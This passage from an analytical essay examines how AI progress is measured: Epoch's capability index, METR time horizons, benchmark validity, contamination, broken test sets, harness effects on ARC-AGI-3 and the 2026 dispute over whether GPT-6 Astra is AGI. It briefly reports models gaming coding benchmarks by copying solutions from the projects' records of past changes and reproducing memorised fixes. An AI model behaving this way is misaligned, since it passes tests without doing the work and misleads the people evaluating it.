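C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once.

For example, let α be 1 throughout. An old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By the formula, its capability is one unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and one unit below that of the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. A new model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and two units above the old model. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy benchmark, which anyone could check by running the test. A chain of such overlaps can connect two models that share no benchmark.

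The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is also set by convention. A model at 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one at 100, and Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". The value is easier to interpret when converted into expected benchmark scores. GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, scored 8% on the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, scored 19%. The same gap of about three points would make almost no difference on a benchmark that both models had nearly mastered.

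In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By late 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, but the ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores. An ECI score therefore doesn't compare models with people, and that comparison is awkward to add. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single number can't capture both patterns, so the post uses four.

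### What a steeper line means

Both measures can show whether progress has sped up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimated capability rises in a roughly straight line over time, even though the formula doesn't use dates. A lasting change in the slope would suggest a change in AI development.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to see whether progress had sped up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This conclusion depends partly on models that the public can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a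 single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

The slope also doesn't show what caused it. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public report. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

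Faster progress on one kind of task may not extend to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier for companies to train models on them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure the speed of progress in general capability. Saying that the speed has doubled requires a scale on which every step is equally large, as with degrees Celsius, and he thinks existing measures can at best put models in order. Under Epoch's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, but equal steps in odds may not be equal steps in anything people care about. If a test consisted of making scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes would matter far more than a rise from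 90% to 95%. People who accept the ECI scale can therefore check a claim that progress on it is twice as fast, but the claim could be true without AI becoming useful or dangerous twice as fast.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics of the time horizon often point out that it mostly covers software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a one-week horizon in software is weak evidence of the horizon in a field such as nursing.

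The human times are also open to question. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a small and biased sample of its own peers. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute, and if the slowest ones tended to give up, the recorded times make hard tasks look too short. The times can also make tasks look too long. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire.

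METR argues that using a 50% success rate as the standard hardly affects the trend, though the standard can seem strange because a worker who fails half the time would not keep most jobs. On METR's original tasks, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable.

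OpenAI's own figures cast some doubt on this reply. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, but an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because it uses only two points for each month and the 80% horizons lie well outside the ranges OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests that agents doing real work can quickly get better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

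Naam's estimate for OpenAI is similar, at 16 minutes for 80% success after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He attributes the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR had found earlier that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they were improving at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks.

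METR's new tests include work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high ECI score doesn't guarantee success at such work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

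METR has also proposed a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial of the measure on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and above those budgets people achieved more for the same money. The $2,500 figure is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

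### From a trend to a date

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They argued that even a large error in the horizons would not change this forecast much. If every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach one month about two years later, because it would need a little over three more doublings at seven months each.

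This works only if the doublings continue. METR says an exponential curve fitted its original data much better than a straight line and that it has seen no sign of slowing. But it notes that growth that will level off looks exponential at first, so the data can't rule out a plateau. *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had apparently not begun by November.

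Neither measure can establish that superhuman AI is possible, because a horizon that has grown to 40 hours might still stop at 400. A plateau would not prove it impossible either. Neither scale includes a threshold for AGI, so anyone who wants to predict when AGI will arrive has to choose a threshold, such as a horizon of a month, and explain why a system that can do a month's work on well-specified software tasks would also match people at everything else.

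## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

A long time horizon on software tasks shows that a model can do software tasks, but people usually want to conclude more. Supporters of measurement treat a high score on a good test as evidence of a wider ability, while critics suspect that something else produced the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

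*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into an ability, a task that stands for it and a scoring rule. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the answer key. A score of 90% shows that the model gave the listed answer to nine in ten problems. To conclude that the model reasons well, a reader has to assume that the problems represent mathematical reasoning, that the answer key is right, that the model hadn't already seen the key, that the model's developers didn't tune it to this kind of problem, and that the model did the work rather than the software around it. Each of these assumptions has failed for some well-known benchmark.

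### Tasks that do not represent the ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has a room for carrots and a room for tall things. One example is GLUE, a set of tests that its designers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The designers informally asked colleagues for proposals, collected 30, and chose among them mostly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. All the tasks were in English and involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result “an important milestone toward general AI”.

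Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and made for a particular context. A finite sample can represent something much larger if it is drawn fairly from a known population, which is how an opinion poll can describe millions of people by questioning a thousand. But nobody has a list of everything people do with language from which to draw such a sample. This is why Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for narrow, well-described tasks. For example, a company that wants software to transcribe its customers' phone calls can test it on a random sample of those calls.

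Bean and colleagues checked how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences for new language model benchmarks. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 for detailed review. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

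These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. But the review gives examples of how convenient questions can mislead. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for instance, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

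*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity by comparing benchmarks with each other. If several benchmarks all measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from knowledge tests. But across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model.

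This result means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is better evidence that a model is strong in general than that it is strong at reasoning. It doesn't prove that tests of reasoning and knowledge measure the same thing, because, as with Krakauer's general factor, some models may be better than others at almost everything.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model reads the existing code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix that has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers checked each problem, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised companies to stop reporting scores on it.

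One reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. The original problems and their fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on both. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

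This shows that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. The best evidence of the effect on scores is 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

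The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes that lacked a specific function name, which the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out. That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model with no inside knowledge might struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. The audit would have missed most tests that are too easy to pass, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

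OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but within months it had audited that too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. Some reject correct fixes and others accept incomplete ones. The best models scored 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past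 changes.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is mostly secret, so contamination is less of a concern. But in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the benchmark, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A flawed benchmark can therefore still show which of two models is better, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed level, which most claims about AGI require.

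### When the test becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. A score on a programming test may at first be a good guide to programming skill, because developers have little reason to raise the score except by improving that skill. Once customers and investors start comparing companies by the score, the companies have a reason to raise it in other ways, and it can rise faster than the skill.

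This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when researchers keep whatever improves their results on a popular benchmark, their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. Raji and colleagues give an example from the 1960s, when the popularity of chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching many moves ahead and neglect other problems and methods. Some companies do cheat. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, broke the rules of a well-known image-recognition benchmark and used the result in its marketing.

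A common defence is to keep the test questions secret. A model can't memorise the questions while they stay secret, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar ones, or test many versions and publish the best result. Suppose a company has 100 versions that would each get 50% of all possible questions of some kind right, and it tries them all on the same 100 secret questions. If chance affects each version's score independently, the scores will typically vary by about five percentage points either way, and the best will probably be about 62%. The company has gained twelve points without improving the model or seeing the questions. On a second secret set, used only once, the best version would score about 50%.

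Secret questions are also rarely hidden from everyone. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on them, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outside readers can't check the hidden problems. According to a discussion of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader noticed that a formula in FrontierMath's first public example made no sense, and the example's author had it fixed.

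### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and the harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the test's set of small games without instructions.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the table compares the harnesses at the same settings.

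| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to lost memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests with these settings are a better guide to real use because its products use them too. The comparison with people also supports keeping the reasoning, because human players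 remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A person who knew she would forget her thoughts after every move could still do well by writing good notes. The harness therefore tests a real ability, but it is a much stricter test than the one the human players took.

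The choice of harness can make an advance look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW also argues that the 99.9% was scored by an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model, though it concedes that any developer can switch on the same features.

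Testing other models in similar harnesses can show whether a high score comes from the model or the harness. Sol still scored only 38.3% with its memory restored, so memory alone doesn't explain Astra's near-perfect score, although the two models played different sets of games. But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% with the developers' own harness. If that result holds up, a good enough harness can make up for a weaker model.

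The kind of help a harness gives matters more than the number of points it adds. If its designers had studied the games and written a program for solving mazes, a high score would partly measure the designers' intelligence. Letting the model remember its earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games. In a separate trial that let Astra run code, it wrote its own maze solver. The model deserves the credit for that, though the human players had no such tools. So 99.9% is probably the better estimate of how well Astra will play such games in OpenAI's products, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models. Even the lower figure may be above the average person's score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because the scoring penalises unnecessary moves.

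### Corrections and advance predictions

Supporters of measurement can reply that people could find these flaws because the tests were written down, just as critics could recalculate the 83% estimate of 2019. Critics have nothing similar to correct in a bare opinion. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can open one of the faulty programming problems and see that its tests require a function the description never mentions. ARC Prize responded to the dispute over harnesses by running both and promising to publish both results from now on.

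This is a good reply, but correction can be slow. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI advised against it, and companies promoted many models with its scores during that time. The search for errors may also be one-sided, since companies have more reason to investigate a test that makes their models look bad. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness after a puzzlingly low score, and SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, though it also audited SWE-bench Pro while scores were rising fast. Outside checks help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, also labels that benchmark "Flawed".

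Correcting errors also doesn't make a test representative. FrontierMath now has a better answer key, but it still includes only problems whose answers a computer can easily check, so a high score is little evidence that a model can choose a worthwhile question or explain a proof. Raji and colleagues make the same point about their museum, which still wouldn't contain everything in the world if it added more rooms.

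Successful predictions would be much stronger evidence of validity. If a score measures an ability, it should predict how well a model does on new tasks that need the same ability. In a limited version of this test, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the models' answers on pairs of benchmarks and checked whether one shared ability predicted the hidden answers as well as two separate ones did. But the hidden answers came from the same benchmarks as the rest. A harder test would use tasks that other people write later, with the predictions published before any model attempts the tasks.

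ARC Prize made an informal prediction of this kind before launching ARC-AGI-3. It expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels, so the prediction was wrong, as ARC Prize has acknowledged.

Comparisons made after the fact suggest that some scores would be poor predictors. Besides the mismatch with users' votes, Dhar and colleagues found that differences between models on ARC-AGI did not carry over to practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. TNW reports that Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, despite its huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who took ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of general ability would presumably have predicted a large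 gain on the index too.

A score would count as evidence of a particular ability only if it also predicted better than a model's release date does, because newer models are better at almost everything. The same method could help settle the argument over harnesses. Once ARC Prize has published both scores for about a dozen models, researchers could test which set better predicts how quickly the models learn an unfamiliar piece of office software.

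## Who sets the threshold for AGI, and whether there is one

Even a valid test only produces a score, and somebody has to decide what score is enough for AGI. In September 2026, prominent people said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI and others denied it, although the two sides had never agreed on what would count as AGI.

### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was “not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era”, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where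 he called AGI a “blurry thing” and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross “most people's AGI threshold”. That phrase is the closest he came to a test. A survey could check it but would only show how people use the term, and Turing had already called it absurd to answer such questions by survey.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third declaration. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a definition he didn't mention in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen. If AGI had already arrived in March, Huang must have meant something different by the term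 in September.

OpenAI's own leaders disagreed too. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that about a week before the briefing, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

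Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he complained of “no evidence and no definitions” and of “a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat”. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since NVIDIA made the chips that trained Astra. This incentive is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

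The AGI Society tried to supply the missing test by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra's published scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 41.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark, and nobody had directly tested it on some other proposed components of general intelligence. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

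ARC Prize may have had more reason than any other group to declare AGI after Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, but it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so they sample only a small part of what people learn to do. A system would have to learn these games to meet the definition, but it would also have to show that it could learn everything else. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

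Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly told Information Age that the test measures a specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. He also said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This would be easy to check once somebody named the things. But Walsh was asking whether Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and most definitions require less. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires median human performance on most cognitive tasks, so a system could be AGI and still occasionally fail at something an eight-year-old can do.

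### Ten tasks that opponents agreed on

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had agreed on well before Astra existed. Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, expects much faster progress than Marcus does. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if the systems succeed, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they fail.

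At these stakes, Brundage breaks even only if the chance of success is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The two men say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Marcus's side of the bet is favourable at any lower probability, so his acceptance is weak evidence of his own estimate. His separate forecast is more informative. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he expected no single system to solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

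The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents these as things a well-educated adult can do, which is clearly untrue of the screenplay. Marcus and Brundage took the criteria from two of Marcus's essays, on AGI and on intelligence equal to that of leading humans, so the list mixes two standards. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, so if three require the talent of the best people in the world, a machine that equalled a well-educated adult in everything would fail. Completing only seven tasks would therefore not be strong evidence against AGI, though completing eight would be strong evidence for it.

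The judges will also need a standard for "Oscar-calibre". Because the bet refers to "AI systems", they may have to rule on whether one system must do all eight tasks or whether specialists could split them, with one program writing screenplays and another playing games. Even so, a believer and a sceptic agreed on the list, the pass mark and the deadline before either knew the result, which nobody had done for the claims about Astra.

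### Who moved the goalposts

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-component definition of AGI, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the harder list of tasks. The charge is partly fair. Someone who has endorsed two thresholds can always appeal to the higher one, and people who hear "this is not AGI" may not know which he means. But Marcus didn't invent the list to exclude Astra, since he was already making forecasts about its tasks in 2025.

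People can also lower the threshold for AGI. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that the leading labs, having made AGI their goal, now try to erase the distinction between machine and human that the field once worked to preserve. An executive who drops one definition and announces success without offering another changes the threshold at least as much as a critic who adds a task.

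Critics answer that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence, so replacing them was right. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended replacing tests in an essay published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting silly mistakes by the language model GPT-3, and others predicted that the next version would avoid them. Pinker thought it would not be cheating to look for new mistakes then, because scientists never settle an empirical question with one fixed test, but build more sensitive instruments as they learn more.

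This is a good defence for the question that most interested Pinker, which was whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. Many kinds of evidence bear on that question, including his observation that GPT-3 was trained on about half a trillion words, while children speak fairly well after three years. The defence is weaker when the claim is about what a machine can do. If a critic says that no language model will write a usable legal brief and then one does, the critic was wrong, even if the model works very differently from a lawyer.

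Critics who call an old test a poor proxy for intelligence should also be able to name an ability that people expected only an intelligent machine to have, and that the machine which passed the test still lacks. This was easy with Deep Blue, which couldn't explain what checkmate was. But if passing a test showed little about intelligence, then failing it also showed little, and critics who used to cite those failures have to give them up as evidence. Someone who has several times overestimated what a test would prove ought also to be less confident about the test they now favour.

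### No bright line, but already across it

In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that AGI has no sharp threshold and that existing systems nonetheless qualify as AGI. If they are right about the threshold, the argument over exactly where to set it may be misguided. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and collects replies from philosophers.

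Chen and his co-authors use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They hold that “any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary” but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Some people are certainly bald, for instance, even though no particular number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. Similarly, humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it. For other cases, Chen and his co-authors propose the method we use with each other, which is to infer understanding from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside anyone's head. They argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

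They also argue that several supposed requirements are unnecessary. A system that only answers when asked, like the Oracle of Delphi, could still be intelligent. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, so a machine shouldn't need a body. In their view, needing huge amounts of text to learn doesn't rule out intelligence either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This argument conflicts with ARC Prize's definition, under which AGI must learn as efficiently as a person.

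The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would talk like a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because conversations of 1,000 characters with an alphabet of 30 symbols would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. That doesn't affect Maudlin's objection, which is conceptual. Chen and his co-authors could reply that they define AGI by what a system can do, so a machine using the table would count as AGI.

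Maudlin has a better argument, which applies even if only performance matters. When we judge another person, we already know they have a human brain, which tells us a lot about abilities we haven't tested. A woman who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly remember what somebody told her yesterday. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. We demand little evidence from people because of this prior knowledge, so it isn't unfair to demand more from a machine. Testers therefore have to check each important ability directly instead of inferring it from the others, though this doesn't show that current systems lack general intelligence.

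The lack of a sharp boundary for AGI also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Chen and his co-authors need current systems to be clear cases of AGI, as a man with no hair is a clear case of baldness, and their opponents deny that current systems are clear cases.

### Thresholds as choices of value

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that the two sides are disagreeing about a matter of fact. She told Information Age that OpenAI's definition, which refers to “economically valuable work”, contains a value judgement. What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the definition puts economic productivity ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgement. For example, hospitals pay for nursing work similar to what people do unpaid for relatives at home. If a country started paying family carers,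 that could change how close a machine is to AGI under this definition, even if the machine stayed the same.

The alternative definition, "generally smarter than humans", does not depend on wages, but Johnson considers it hard to measure. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By her own reasoning, it would be more accurate to say that nobody can tell, since without a stable definition it is as hard to show that Astra is not AGI as to show that it is.

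The vagueness of the term may benefit the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that firms such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Altman himself has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Huxiu compares influential definitions from OpenAI, François Chollet, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and complains that the people who set the standard are also the ones being judged by it. It concludes that AGI is a standard people agree on rather than a fact they discover.

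The best reply to Johnson's objection is that people often measure things that depend on values. A poverty line reflects a judgement about what nobody should have to go without, but once a government has chosen one, statisticians who disagree about politics can count the people below it and get the same number. Likewise, a definition of AGI could include a choice about which abilities matter, and people could still use it to determine clearly whether a given machine qualifies. The objection does mean that a laboratory can't discover the right threshold by running more tests. Somebody has to choose it, and people affected by the choice can reasonably ask why the company selling the product should be the one to make it.

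Huxiu also argues that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, since nobody would be arguing if it had. This doesn't follow if the people arguing mean different things by AGI.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Pinker went further in his exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, calling the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, like a power to solve any problem. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy, for example, is clever only if the team wants to win, and only under certain rules. He therefore argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds “just better and better gadgets” rather than a superintelligence.

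Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he offered an example he thought almost anybody would accept. He imagined a computer that could say whatever Albert Einstein would have said in a given situation, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If it were joined by similar versions of Jane Austen and the mathematician John von Neumann, and thousands of copies worked together, they would soon dominate intellectual life.

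Pinker objected that Einstein was not especially wise about world politics, and that speeding him up would not make him wiser. Speed also helps less than it seems to when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits more complex in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Physicists would also still have to build the particle accelerators and wait for the data.

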